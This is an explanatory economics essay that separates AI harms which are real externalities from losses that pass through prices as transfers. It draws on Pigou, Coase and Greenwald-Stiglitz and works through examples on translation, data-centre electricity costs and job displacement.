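# Which AI Harms Are Externalities and Which Are Transfers Through Prices

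## Two ways to impose a loss on someone else

In economics, an externality is an effect of one party's choice on others that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for. In the textbook case, a factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the extra washing that smoke causes in the houses downwind. There are two kinds of externality. A technological externality, also called a real externality, directly changes what others can produce or enjoy, whether or not computers are involved. A pecuniary externality works only through prices or wages, so one side of the market gains what the other loses. When city-dwellers buy second homes in a village, house prices rise, so young villagers pay more for a house and the villagers who sell to them receive the extra money.

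Artificial intelligence can hurt people in both ways. It can take over a worker's tasks, cause an accident, fill the internet with false or worthless text, and draw its developers into a race in which each cuts corners to keep up. Taxes, liability rules and compulsory insurance are the usual proposals for making AI firms pay for such harms. These remedies suit some of the harms well, but other losses are matched by someone else's gain, and a tax designed for pollution is the wrong remedy for those.

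The difference is easy to state in symbols. Write u_i for the well-being of person i, x_i for the goods and leisure she consumes, and a_j for something that party j does. With a technological externality, j's action sits inside her utility function:

u_i = u_i(x_i, a_j)

She can be worse off when a_j rises even if her consumption stays the same. For a firm, the action enters the production function, y_i = f_i(z_i, a_j), where z_i is its inputs and y_i its output. A laundry next to a smoky factory gets fewer clean sheets from the same soap and labour.

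With a pecuniary externality, a_j is missing from the function and appears only in the budget:

u_i = u_i(x_i), subject to p(a_j) · x_i ≤ m_i(p(a_j))

Here p is the list of prices and m_i is the value of everything she has to spend or sell, including her time, so m_i also depends on prices. Party j can make her poorer only by changing what she pays or earns.

For small price changes, the gains and losses cancel exactly. Let s_i be the amount of a good that person i sells minus the amount she buys, so that s_i is negative for a net buyer. A price rise of dp is worth s_i · dp to her. Every unit sold is also bought, so the s_i sum to zero across the market, and so do the gains and losses. They need not cancel when one person's action directly enters another's utility function. For example, a thousand households can lose from smoke without anyone gaining an equal sum.

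### A translator, a client and a bystander

Suppose a translator charges $60 for a document, and her time is worth $40 in other work. An AI firm starts offering translations for $10 a document, which cost it $8 to produce. The client finds the two translations equally good and switches, which saves the client $50 and earns the AI firm $2. The translator gives up a $60 job for $40 of other work, so she loses $20, leaving a net gain of $32 across the three of them.

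Counting only the resources used gives the same number. The old method used $40 worth of the translator's time and the new one uses $8 worth of computing, so the saving is $32. Her $20 loss is not part of that sum because the money went to the client. It was the part of her fee above what her time would earn elsewhere. The client's other $30 and the firm's $2 make up the $32 saving.

Now suppose the same service causes $35 of damage to a bystander who neither ordered nor sold the translation. Nobody gains that $35, so it is a deadweight loss, and the net result falls to minus $3.

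| | Service without damage | Service with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Client | +$50 | +$50 |
| AI firm | +$2 | +$2 |
| Translator | −$20 | −$20 |
| Bystander | $0 | −$35 |
| Net result | +$32 | −$3 |

If nobody makes them pay for the damage, the client and the firm strike the same deal in both columns. Their private interest leads them to the right decision in the first column, even though they ignore the translator's loss, but to the wrong one in the second, because they ignore the bystander's.

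The translator's loss would not reduce the net gain even if it were larger than the bystander's, because each extra dollar she loses is an extra dollar the client saves. If she had charged $90 instead of $60, she would now lose $50, the client would save $80, and the net gain would still be $32.

### Losses through prices in an efficient market

Market economies produce losses like the translator's all the time. When a second bakery opens, the first one has to cut its prices. A good harvest can ruin a farmer who was counting on high prices. Economists nonetheless hold that competitive markets with complete insurance and credit are efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off.

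If a planner offered an arrangement that everyone preferred to the market's, each person would receive a basket she liked better than the one she bought. She did not buy it, so at market prices it must cost more than she had to spend. Together, the planner's baskets would therefore cost more than everything the economy yields at those prices. But competitive firms have already chosen the production plans worth most at those prices, so the economy cannot supply the planner's baskets.

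The argument fails at its first step when smoke is involved, because people care about clean air but no shop sells it. We therefore can't infer anything from the fact that a household did not buy more of it. Complete insurance and credit matter for a similar reason. People care about having money if a machine takes over their trade, and if nobody sells insurance against that, something they value has no price.

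Where the conditions hold, a tax meant to correct the translator's loss would do harm. To leave her no worse off, it must keep the job with her at $60, which takes a tax of at least $52 on the AI service, which costs $8. The client would then still pay $60, the translator would still spend $40 worth of time on a job that $8 of computing could do, and the $32 gain would be lost. A tax of $20, equal to her loss, would not protect her. The service would cost $28, the client would still switch, and the treasury would collect money that the client or the firm would otherwise have kept. If the AI service instead cost $25 to run, using it would save $15 of resources compared with the translator, but the $20 tax would raise its cost to $45. She could underbid it, and the $15 would be lost.

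The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou considered this kind of loss in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920, revised until 1932). Some writers had argued that the social value of a new production method should be reduced by any loss it caused in the value of existing plant. Pigou called this "a somewhat specious fallacy". Their reasoning would justify making railways compensate canals, or refusing licences to motor buses to protect the municipal trams. In a footnote, he extended the point to labour. By the same reasoning, the state could forbid machinery that replaced skilled mechanics, and keep the ban until the generation with that skill had died.

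His proof has two steps. First, a new machine takes a sale from an old one only if the new machine's full cost is below the old machine's running cost. Second, when that happens, the buyer's price falls by as much as the old machine's owner would have netted on the sale, so the buyer gains what the owner loses.

An obvious objection is that firms will hesitate to build expensive plant if the next invention can wipe out its earnings. Pigou granted this, and agreed that protection against obsolescence might speed up the introduction of some improvements. But he answered that protection also keeps inferior methods in use and slows invention, because people are more likely to improve on the best methods when they can watch them at work. He thought this almost certainly tipped the balance against protection. His conclusion depends on a judgement about how invention happens, so it is weaker than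 his two-step proof.

None of this makes the translator's loss fair. An economy can be efficient even if one family owns nearly everything. Twenty dollars may matter far more to the translator than fifty dollars do to the client. According to *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?* (Medema 2020), Pigou himself accepted that gains in output at the expense of labourers and the poor could do more harm to wider welfare than they were worth.

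The remedy is different. The client and the AI firm gain $52 between them. If $25 of that goes to the translator, she ends up $5 ahead, they end up $27 ahead, and the total gain is still $32. Severance pay, income support or a general tax on high incomes could each achieve part of this redistribution without discouraging the switch itself. Whether she has a just claim to the money depends on things like need, promises and how far others encouraged her to rely on her trade. Her claim can be strong even though no market has failed. Conversely, soot that settles on a millionaire's orchard is still waste, even if nobody pities the owner.

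### From Pigou to Scitovsky

Economists took time to reach this distinction, and Pigou got part of it wrong. He started from divergences between what an investment yields to the investor, which he called private net product, and what it yields to everyone, which he called social net product. In the case most relevant here, one person serves a paying customer and incidentally harms third parties who cannot enforce compensation. His examples included smoke, rabbits that overrun a neighbour's land, and motor cars that wear out the roads.

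However, Pigou had also argued in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912) that a competitive industry with rising costs produces too much and should pay a tax, even if it does no such disservice. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald 2013) traces how that argument failed.

Suppose wheat growers rent 100 plots of land at $10 each. They take on one more plot, and the extra demand raises the rent on every plot to $10.10, so their total bill rises from $1,000 to $1,020.10. Pigou's method mistakenly counts the whole $20.10 increase as the cost of expanding. Only $10.10 of it pays for the extra plot. The other $10 is higher rent on the original 100 plots, and it all goes to the landowners. The American economist Allyn Young pointed this out in a 1913 review, writing that higher prices for land "merely represent transferences of purchasing power".

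In 1920 Pigou conceded the point about rents but kept his general claim, and he offered a new example in which two roads join the same two places. Frank Knight, another American economist, later worked it out in detail. One road is broad but poor, and the other is good but narrow. Suppose the broad road always takes 30 minutes, while the narrow one takes 10 minutes plus one more for every truck on it. Drivers choose the narrow road until it has 20 trucks and also takes 30 minutes, so it no longer saves anyone time. If ten of those trucks moved back to the broad road, their trips would still take 30 minutes, while the ten that stayed would each save ten minutes.

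In McDonald's notation, V₂ is the number of trucks on the narrow road, C₂(V₂) the cost of a trip there and C₁ the constant cost of a trip on the broad road. One more truck on the narrow road raises the total cost of all trips there by

C₂ + V₂ · (dC₂/dV₂)

A driver considers only the first term, his own trip. The second term is the delay he imposes on all the trucks. Traffic divides efficiently when the whole expression equals C₁, so the right toll is V₂ · (dC₂/dV₂). With the numbers above and ten trucks, the toll equals the monetary value of ten minutes.

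The wheat growers and the truckers both face costs that rise with use, and on a graph the two cases can look identical. But the growers' higher rent goes to a landowner, while no one gains the time truckers lose in a queue. The two-road case does call for a charge because of that lost time, not because of Pigou's general claim about rising costs. Knight (1924), in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, traced the problem to the road's lack of an owner. A private owner of the narrow road would charge a rent that limited traffic to the socially best level. Pigou conceded Young's criticism that same year and dropped the road example from his second edition. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s, and London introduced a congestion charge in 2003.

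The names came later, probably from Jacob Viner. Gehrke (2019), in *Three outstanding NOeG presentations*, recounts how Viner presented his paper on cost curves to Vienna's economic society in September 1930 and published it in 1931. Gehrke also sets out a formula for an industry's supply price that shows neatly what Viner was separating. If Q is the industry's output, a(Q) the inputs needed per unit and w(Q) the prices of those inputs, then the supply price is p = a(Q) · w(Q), and it changes with output by

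dp/dQ = a · (dw/dQ) + w · (da/dQ)

The first term covers the rise in input prices, which is a pecuniary effect. The second covers the rise in the quantity of inputs used per unit of output, which is a technological effect when one firm's expansion causes other firms to need more inputs for each unit they produce.

By 1954, when Scitovsky published *Two Concepts of External Economies*, the phrase "external economies" could refer to either kind, depending on who used it. According to Medema, Scitovsky called the concept "one of the most elusive in the economic literature". *Note historique sur les effets externes* (Laffont 1975) also describes two lines of research, one on pecuniary externalities and one on technological ones.

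Economists' attention to harms like smoke has been uneven since Pigou. Medema found almost no discussion of them in economics journals between 1920 and the mid-1950s. Major books on welfare economics mentioned them in passing or assumed they did not exist.

### The Pigouvian tax and Coase's objection

The standard remedy for a technological externality is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit does to others. Let a firm sell q units at price p, with production cost c(q) and damage to others D(q). Without a tax, the firm expands output until p = c′(q). Efficiency requires p = c′(q) + D′(q), so the tax per unit should equal D′(q), measured at the efficient quantity. It would be wrong to base the tax on total damage, or on the damage per unit at today's output if damage rises faster than output. Pigou cited special taxes on alcohol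 and the petrol duty that paid for roads as examples.

In the translation example, a $35 tax raises the cost of the AI service to $43 a document. The translator will work for anything above $40, so she can underbid the service and win back the work. That is the right result, because the switch to AI would have caused a net loss of $3. Charging for the damage is better than charging for each document. If a check that costs $5 would prevent the harm, a firm that pays for damage will buy the check, and $27 of the original $32 gain remains.

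Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that this framing hides the real choice, because harm is reciprocal. Smoke hurts the neighbours, but stopping it hurts the factory and its customers. The task is "to avoid the more serious harm", and we cannot identify that harm by calling one side the polluter.

In his main example, a cattle-raiser and a farmer are neighbors. Each extra steer tramples more of the crop, and the third destroys three tons, worth $3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, which he turns down if he keeps it. Either way the steer costs him $3, so the law changes who pays whom but not the size of his herd.

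A second example bears more directly on the Pigouvian tax. The farmer spends $10 to raise a crop worth $12, for a profit of $2. The cattle would do $3 of measured damage to the crop, but leaving the field uncultivated would cost the farmer only $2. A cattle-raiser who is liable for damage can pay the farmer between $2 and $3 not to plant, and both gain. The bystander in the translation example may also be able to avoid the damage for less than it would cost him. If a $3 precaution on his side would prevent the $35 of damage, the cheapest arrangement is AI translation plus the precaution, with a net gain of $29. A fixed tax of $35 a document would send the work back to the translator and forfeit that gain.

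Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", though people often remember him for the claim that private bargains take care of externalities. The parties have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When smoke drifts over a whole city, the costs of doing this can exceed the gains from a bargain, and Coase thought direct regulation might then do better. He added that regulation also has costs, and that doing nothing sometimes costs least.

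His reasoning also helps explain the translator's case. She is already bargaining with the client, because she can cut her fee to anything above $40. The client compares that offer with the $10 alternative and turns it down, so the decision takes the value of her time elsewhere into account without a tax. The bystander makes no offer to anyone, and may not learn of the translation until the damage is done.

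### Three questions for each harm

For any AI harm, it helps to ask whether anyone gains what the victim loses. Usually someone gains only part of it. When a translator loses work to an AI service, the client may keep the fees she would have earned, but no one gains the months she spends looking for work.

The next thing to check is whether the prices reflect real costs. The $32 gain was calculated on the assumption that they do. If the translator finds no other work, so that her time is worth nothing instead of $40, the switch produces a net loss of $8, because the client and the firm still gain $52 but she loses the full $60. If she could not have bought insurance against losing her trade, the total also omits what that protection would have been worth to her.

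The last question is whether anyone can measure the harm and trace it to the party that caused it. For smoke, this was partly possible. Pigou cites a 1918 investigation by Manchester's Air Pollution Advisory Board, which collected 100 comparable statements of household washing costs in Manchester and another 100 in the cleaner town of Harrogate. Working-class households in Manchester spent 7½ pence a week more on fuel and washing materials, which came to over £290,000 a year for the city. The figure excluded the labour of washing and did not show which chimneys the soot came from. Still, the investigators could compare Manchester with a cleaner town and measure a loss that recurred every week, neither of which is possible for a catastrophic accident that has never happened.

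## When a loss through prices is also a waste

In the example, the translator's $20 loss did not reduce the total because the money went to someone else. That reasoning assumes that people can make every trade that would benefit both sides, including trades that protect them against future losses. It also assumes that prices match the real cost of what people buy. If either assumption is wrong, part of a loss through prices can be a waste, and a government may be able to change people's choices in a way that leaves everyone better off.

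### Missing insurance and credit

Suppose a worker and the owner of a firm each earn $100, and two futures are equally likely. In the ordinary future, nothing changes. In the AI future, AI moves $40 from wages to profits, leaving the worker with $60 and the owner with $140. Their incomes add up to $200 either way.

Economists often assume that a person's well-being rises with the logarithm of income c, so that an extra dollar is worth 1/c. For the worker, an extra dollar is worth 1/60 in the AI future and 1/100 in the ordinary future, so she would give up as much as (1/60) ÷ (1/100), or $1.67, in the ordinary future for each extra dollar in the AI future. For the owner, the ratio is (1/140) ÷ (1/100), so he would give up a dollar in the AI future for as little as $0.71 in the ordinary one. Both gain from trading at any price between $0.71 and $1.67.

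If they could trade a dollar in one future for a dollar in the other, the worker would pay the owner $20 in the ordinary future and receive $20 from him in the AI future. The last column below gives the certain income that each would value as much as the gamble.

| | Ordinary future | AI future | Equivalent certain income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker without insurance | $100 | $60 | $77.46 |
| Owner without insurance | $100 | $140 | $118.32 |
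| Worker with insurance | $80 | $80 | $80.00 |
| Owner with insurance | $120 | $120 | $120.00 |

Without the contract, the certain incomes add up to $195.78 instead of $200, so the two of them together lose $4.22 even though the economy produces just as much.

The gain comes from sharing risk, not from reducing inequality. If the worker had $60 in both futures and the owner had $140 in both, neither would give up a dollar in one future for less than a dollar in the other, so no trade could help them both. Moving money to the worker might still be fair, but it would make the owner worse off.

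No insurer sells the worker this contract. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, suggest that markets for payments that depend on future events may fail more often than any others, and note that "We do not insure people on their earning abilities". An insurer that sold it would attract workers who already expected to lose their jobs, and insured workers would have less reason to retrain.

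A government can sometimes help both people even without selling insurance. Suppose it adopts a rule that makes firms automate slightly less in the AI future, so that wages there are $1 higher and profits $1 lower. It also has the worker pay the owner 50 cents whichever future arrives. She ends up 50 cents worse off in the ordinary future and 50 cents better off in the AI future, and the owner the reverse. Both prefer this to the original outcome, because she would have paid up to 83 cents for the rule and he would have accepted as little as 36. Economists call the original market outcome constrained inefficient, because the government can improve it for everyone even while the insurance market is missing.

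Automating less also reduces output. Keeping the first few jobs reduces it very little, because firms were nearly indifferent about automating them, but each further job kept reduces it by more. In this example, the owner could lose up to an extra 19 cents of profit for each dollar that moves to wages and still be better off.

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, showed how general the problem is. They imagine a government that introduces a very small tax t, compensates every household so that nobody is worse or better off, and then checks whether it has money left. The tax makes people buy and produce slightly different things, but they had already chosen what suited them best, so a small change costs them almost nothing. It also changes prices, but buyers lose what sellers gain. If R is the money left over, only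 one kind of effect remains:

dR/dt = Σ_f (∂π_f/∂z_f)(dz_f/dt) − Σ_h (∂E_h/∂z_h)(dz_h/dt)

Here π_f is the profit of firm f, and E_h is what household h must spend to stay as well off as before. The z's are things that affect a firm or household but that it cannot choose, such as smoke, or the average quality of the goods on sale when buyers cannot tell good from bad. Future prices are also z's if some insurance is missing, because a household then bears a risk it cannot insure, and future prices determine how much it gains or loses. Whenever a tax changes one of the z's, either the tax or the matching subsidy will usually leave money over, which the government could share out.

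The sum from the first section, in which the s_i · dp cancelled, shows what changes. Let m_ik be the number of dollars in the ordinary future that person i would give up for one more dollar in future k. The total effect of small price changes is then

Σ_k Σ_i m_ik · s_ik · dp_k

With complete insurance, people trade until m_ik is the same for everyone in each future. We can then factor it out of the inner sum, and the remaining terms add to zero as before. Without insurance, m_ik in the AI future is 5/3 for the worker and 5/7 for the owner, so a wage change that moves one dollar from the owner to the worker in that future creates a net benefit of about 95 cents.

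Greenwald and Stiglitz name two exceptions. People have no reason to trade risks if they are all identical or if none of them minds risk. Lee and Zeckhauser describe a similar exception for people who are "all in the same boat". If a recession cut every income alike, the worker and the owner would gain nothing by trading that risk. They could gain by trading the risk of a shift from wages to profits, because the shift makes the worker poorer exactly when the owner gets richer.

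A translator with savings could hedge against AI taking over her trade by buying shares in AI firms, which would probably rise if that happened. But most people who live on their wages own few shares, and markets may also use existing assets inefficiently. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1986) proved in *Existence, regularity, and constrained suboptimality of competitive allocations* that markets typically do so when assets do not cover every risk.

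Being unable to borrow has the same effect across time. A displaced worker who earns $60 this year and $100 next year, and cannot borrow, would give up $1.67 next year for a dollar now, while a firm with good credit would give up little more than a dollar. Some models of automation depend on this difference.

### Which way the error runs

None of this shows that markets automate too much. Lee and Zeckhauser built two numerical examples in which the errors are in opposite directions. Two groups each make a different good, and everyone decides in advance how much effort to aim at each of two equally likely futures. In the first example, one group is twice as productive in the first future and the other is twice as productive in the second. Without insurance, everyone aims some effort at the future in which they are less productive, as a precaution. Each member of the first group makes 1.115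 units in the first future and 0.4425 in the second.

Everyone would be better off if they all took more risk, making about 1.20 units in their strong future and 0.40 in their weak one. If the first group makes more in its strong future, its product becomes cheaper at the time the other group is poor and most needs low prices. The gain is small, equivalent to everyone having about a quarter of one per cent more of both goods.

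In the second example, one group is equally productive in both futures, and the other is eight times as productive in the first future as in the second. Now everyone gains if they all take less risk. A government that knew only that insurance was missing could not tell whether to encourage or discourage caution.

Dávila and Korinek (2016), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, distinguish distributive externalities, which shift income between people who value it differently, from collateral externalities, which tighten borrowing limits. The size of a distributive externality is the difference in how much the two sides value a dollar in a given future, multiplied by how much they buy or sell and by how far the price moves. The first two factors can be positive or negative, so the direction of the externality is hard to predict.

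A fall in prices can also cause waste by tightening borrowing limits. Suppose layoffs force several families in a town to sell their houses, and the price of a house falls from $200,000 to $190,000. Each buyer gains the $10,000 that the seller loses. But a neighbour who has not sold can now borrow $8,000 less, because her bank lends only up to 80 per cent of her house's value. If she was already at her limit, and each dollar of credit was worth 10 cents more to her than it would cost to repay, she loses $800 that nobody gains.

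The size of this effect is also the product of three things: what an extra dollar of credit is worth to the borrower, how far the limit moves with the asset's price, and how far that price moves when people in the market have more money. The first two cannot be negative, and the third is normally positive. Dávila and Korinek therefore conclude that collateral externalities generally lead people to borrow too much, though investment can be too high or too low.

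They also warn that a crash does not prove inefficiency. Fire sales, in which people short of credit must sell at depressed prices, can be efficient if everyone is fully insured, and waste can occur without any fire sale. By the same reasoning, a steep fall in translators' fees would not by itself show that society had lost anything.

### Prices that differ from real cost

The second assumption fails if the translator has no other use for her time. Switching to AI then wastes the $8 spent on computing.

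The waste occurs only if something keeps her fee from falling. With nothing else to do, she would accept any fee above zero, so she could keep the job by offering to do it for $7. If a minimum rate, an agency's fixed price list or a client who never asks prevents that offer, her fee overstates what her work costs society.

If v is the value of her time elsewhere, the net gain from switching is v − $8. If she has a one-in-five chance of finding the $40 job and her time is otherwise worth nothing, v averages $8 and the switch breaks even. An AI tax high enough to keep all such jobs would therefore do more good than harm only if fewer than a fifth of the translators it protected could find that other work. Above that share, the gains it blocked would exceed the waste it prevented. Letting fees fall, or subsidising employment where jobs are scarce, would address the cause more directly.

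Greenwald and Stiglitz point out that taxes and monopolies also separate prices from costs, so a price change in one market can do damage in another.

### Data centres and household electricity bills

Electricity bills near data centres are a harder case because they combine a transfer, a badly priced cost and pollution. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) treats the whole rise in bills as a likely externality, partly because it falls unequally, often on rural and low-income residents. But an unequal burden does not distinguish an externality from a transfer, because transfers can also fall unequally, as the one from canal owners did when the railways came.

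Much of the recent dispute concerns PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states and the District of Columbia. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and sets the price by auction. *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), written for an Illinois consumer group, reports that this capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. A household that accounts for two kilowatts of capacity would pay about $18 more a month if its supplier passed on the full increase.

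If the plant already exists, its owner receives that $18, so the increase is a transfer. Consumers for Better Grid's *Real Solutions Rising Bills* (2026), a campaign page, says that existing plants now receive billions more without providing anything extra. That may be a good reason to tax the plants' profits or give households a credit on their bills, but it isn't evidence that data centres use too much power. Taxing data centres enough to restore the old price would also stop ones that were willing to pay the full cost of their electricity.

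Data centres account for large sums in PJM's electricity markets, but their share of costs does not measure waste. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports the market monitor's finding that nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions related to data centres. Capacity is only part of the cost of power. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) gives the monitor's figure for PJM's total wholesale costs so far in 2026, which is $56.7 billion, up 46 per cent. Data centre load made up 9 per cent of that total, or about $5 billion.

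Some of the capacity payments may nonetheless buy capacity that nobody needs. PJM's demand forecast includes data centres that developers have proposed but may never build. If the auction leads companies to build plants or keep them open for customers who never arrive, those plants use up real resources. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it took data centres out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily.

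PJM had proposed a partial answer in August. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) reports that new users of 50 megawatts or more would have to arrange their own capacity or, from June 2027, accept power cuts when the grid was under strain. PJM would not buy capacity for users who accepted the cuts, because it would not have to serve them in a heatwave. Each data centre would then have to decide whether reliable power was worth its cost. The plan needed federal approval, and it left the states to decide who would pay if data centres claimed compensation for the cuts.

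Wires and substations raise a different problem, because regulators rather than markets decide who pays for them. Suppose a new data centre needs a $100 million grid upgrade and would earn its owner $60 million before the cost of that upgrade. If the regulated tariff charges the data centre only $20 million and spreads the rest over other customers, the owner gains $40 million and goes ahead. The other customers lose $80 million, so the net loss is $40 million. The harm reaches them through higher bills, but it is more than a transfer because the upgrade uses steel, copper and labour worth more than the project.

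In R Street Institute's *Anatomy of a Pennsylvania Electricity Bill* (2026), an analyst found that regulators had set $122.63 of his own $242.32 bill, or about half. Most of that pays for ordinary poles and wires, so it shows how much of a bill a bad tariff could affect, not how much data centres have added. Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, reports a complaint from advocates in five states that a federal order on large users failed to address who pays for network upgrades.

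The direct remedy is to charge data centres for the grid costs they cause. Ohio's tariff partly does this. According to Faivre and Cen, it requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 still pays for 85, so it has less reason to reserve capacity on speculation and leave other customers with the cost. A tax on each unit of electricity would not discourage this, because a company would pay nothing for capacity it reserved but did not use.

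Emissions are the simplest cost to classify, though the bill may not include them. They are a technological externality. Suppose a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and each tonne does $100 of damage. Each megawatt-hour does $40 of damage to other people, whether a data centre or a bakery uses it. A charge on emissions gives both a reason to use less power or switch to a cleaner source, while a tax on AI computing would apply equally to a data centre that ran on wind. Faivre and Cen add that governments should avoid taxing the same emissions twice.

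### When spending falls short

A transfer can also cause waste by reducing spending. People who live on wages tend to spend more of an extra dollar than shareholders do, so a shift from wages to profits can lower how much households want to buy. Normally a central bank can offset this by cutting interest rates, which encourages borrowing and investment. The shift causes waste only if rates cannot fall far enough, so that firms sell less than they could produce and workers and machines sit idle. Whether AI layoffs would have this effect is disputed.

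### The objection that everything becomes an externality

Nobody can insure against everything, and many people cannot borrow against their future wages. Greenwald and Stiglitz say that imperfect information and incomplete markets describe "for practical purposes, all economies". A critic could conclude that every price change is an externality. On that view, there is no real distinction between waste and transfer, and causing the translator's loss should be taxed just as emitting smoke should.

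This objection can't be answered by saying that a single firm is too small to matter. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that although one firm's effect on a price shrinks as the economy grows, the number of people who face that price grows in proportion, so the total effect does not disappear. Nor can it be answered by saying that missing insurance only reflects the real cost of providing it. The government in their model improves on the market without creating the missing insurance, so the market falls short even after we count that cost.

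A better reply is that the theorem shows that some tax or subsidy would help, but not that a tax on AI would. More smoke does more harm to the people who breathe it, so we know the correction should reduce smoke. Whether a price change helps or harms on balance depends on who is short of money and when. Suppose the translator's clients need her mainly after losing their own jobs, when they must send documents to employers abroad. Cheap AI translation then helps them when they most need the money, and the same theory could support subsidizing it.

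The size of the loss also matters. In the worker and owner example, the missing insurance cost $4.22, while the worker had an even chance of losing $40, an average loss of $20. A tax that treated her entire loss as damage would be far too high. If the amount at risk were $10 instead of $40, the cost of the missing insurance would fall to about 25 cents, because it shrinks roughly with the square of that amount. A small price change is therefore close to a pure transfer even when nobody can insure against it. The critic has a stronger case when AI wipes out most of a household's income.

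These effects are also hard to measure well enough to tax. The Manchester investigators could count what soot added to a household's washing costs, but a government setting the right tax on automation would have to estimate how much displaced workers and shareholders would value an extra dollar in futures that have not happened. Dávila and Korinek's formulas also generally require different tax rates for different people. Greenwald and Stiglitz admit that a model with many market failures at once would not yield their simple policy advice, though they think one effect is sometimes large enough to guide policy. Their example is a tax on alcohol, where it may be enough to know how much the tax reduces accidents.

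Even where the waste is real, there is often a better remedy than taxing the activity. Lee and Zeckhauser say the first-best solution would be to create the missing market. A public scheme that transferred $20 from the worker to the owner in the ordinary future, and $20 from his profits to her in the AI future, would recover the full $4.22 without stopping any useful automation. Unemployment benefits and insurance against lower wages in a new job are rough versions of this scheme.

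The critic can answer that insurance is often missing for good reasons, some of which also apply to the government. The government can make everyone join, which prevents the scheme from filling up with people who already expect to lose their jobs. But it cannot easily tell whether someone is looking hard for work, so it has to leave workers with part of the risk. If that part is large and there is good evidence that automation hurts people mainly when they are already short of money, a modest tax on automation could still help.

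## Job loss as a transfer, and the frictions that make it more

Displacement is the loss of a job or earnings because AI takes over a worker's tasks. Defenders of automation see it as the translator's case on a larger scale. They argue that employers and customers gain at least as much as workers lose, as they did with earlier machines, so a tax that prevents automation makes the country poorer.

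The translator lost work to a direct rival, but AI can also lower the pay of people who keep their jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, show that these pay cuts are transfers too. In their model, an economy produces output Y from capital K and labour, and human workers H and machine workers M do the same work equally well:

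Y = F(K, H + M)

Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and competition sets the wage equal to what one more worker adds to output. An extra machine therefore adds about one wage to output, which goes to its owner. It also makes labour more plentiful, so the wage falls, and makes capital scarcer relative to labour, so the return on capital rises. If F_LL is the change in the wage per extra unit of labour, and F_KL the change in the return on each unit of capital, then

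(H + M) · F_LL + K · F_KL = 0

The first term is the loss to existing workers, human and machine, and the second is the gain to the owners of capital.

Suppose 100 people earn $50,000 each, capital earns $5 million, and labour and capital always split output equally. One new machine lowers the wage by about $248, so the 100 people lose about $24,800 in total. The owners of capital gain about $24,900, and the small difference would vanish with a smaller machine. The machine itself earns almost $50,000, so the country gains overall if it costs less than that to build and run.

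The defenders have some historical support. In *AI, Automation and Taxation*, Bastani and Waldenström (2024) judge that the fears behind the nineteenth-century Luddite riots against machines and Keynes's 1930 warning about "technological unemployment" were exaggerated, because mechanisation created whole new industries and did not impoverish workers. But Korinek and Stiglitz think the first industrial revolution may have hurt an entire generation before wages rose, and that wages rose partly because the public paid for schooling. Owners of very capable machines would have less reason to support that spending.

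### Whether the winners pay

Technological progress lets an economy produce more, so the winners gain more dollars than the losers lose. If the government could move money between them without cost, it could make everyone better off. Korinek and Stiglitz think economists too often stop there. They write that "we economists set ourselves too easy a goal" if economists show only that progress can help everybody and not how to make that happen.

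Moving money has a cost, because taxes discourage some work and investment. The client and the AI firm gained $52 when the translator lost $20. If it costs them $1.50 to deliver a dollar to her, making up her loss costs $30 and leaves them $22 ahead. They can fully compensate her without losing money overall as long as delivering a dollar costs no more than $2.60.

If the AI service costs $38 to run instead of $8, the client and the firm together gain only $22, while the translator loses $20. The switch still produces a net gain of $2, but full compensation is impossible if it costs more than $1.10 to deliver each dollar to the translator, who has good reason to oppose the switch. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers therefore cause the most political trouble per dollar saved.

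Even when the winners can afford to compensate the losers, they may not do so. Innovators as a group benefit if workers accept new technology, but each innovator contributes little to inequality and would rather let the others pay. Korinek and Stiglitz add that some innovators lobby for lower taxes, which leaves less public money for the people their inventions hurt.

They also argue that compensation improves efficiency, not only fairness. If people could have bought insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, the innovators would now owe the workers a payment. They would have had to buy it very early, because by the time anyone can describe AI well enough to insure against it, the premium is already high and a worker who pays it is already poorer. A critic can reply that people now know which side they are on, so compensation takes money from some to give to others.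 The disagreement is about whether to judge the policy from before or after people knew their roles.

### Employment in 2026

So far, AI has not caused job losses large enough to show up across the American economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Employment at the firms studied rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

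Young workers have done worse. Since 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this gap as a 19 per cent shortfall in the exposed occupations relative to the others (89 against 110, with 2022 employment set at 100). About half of the shortfall reflects growth in the less exposed jobs. It was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable shortfall.

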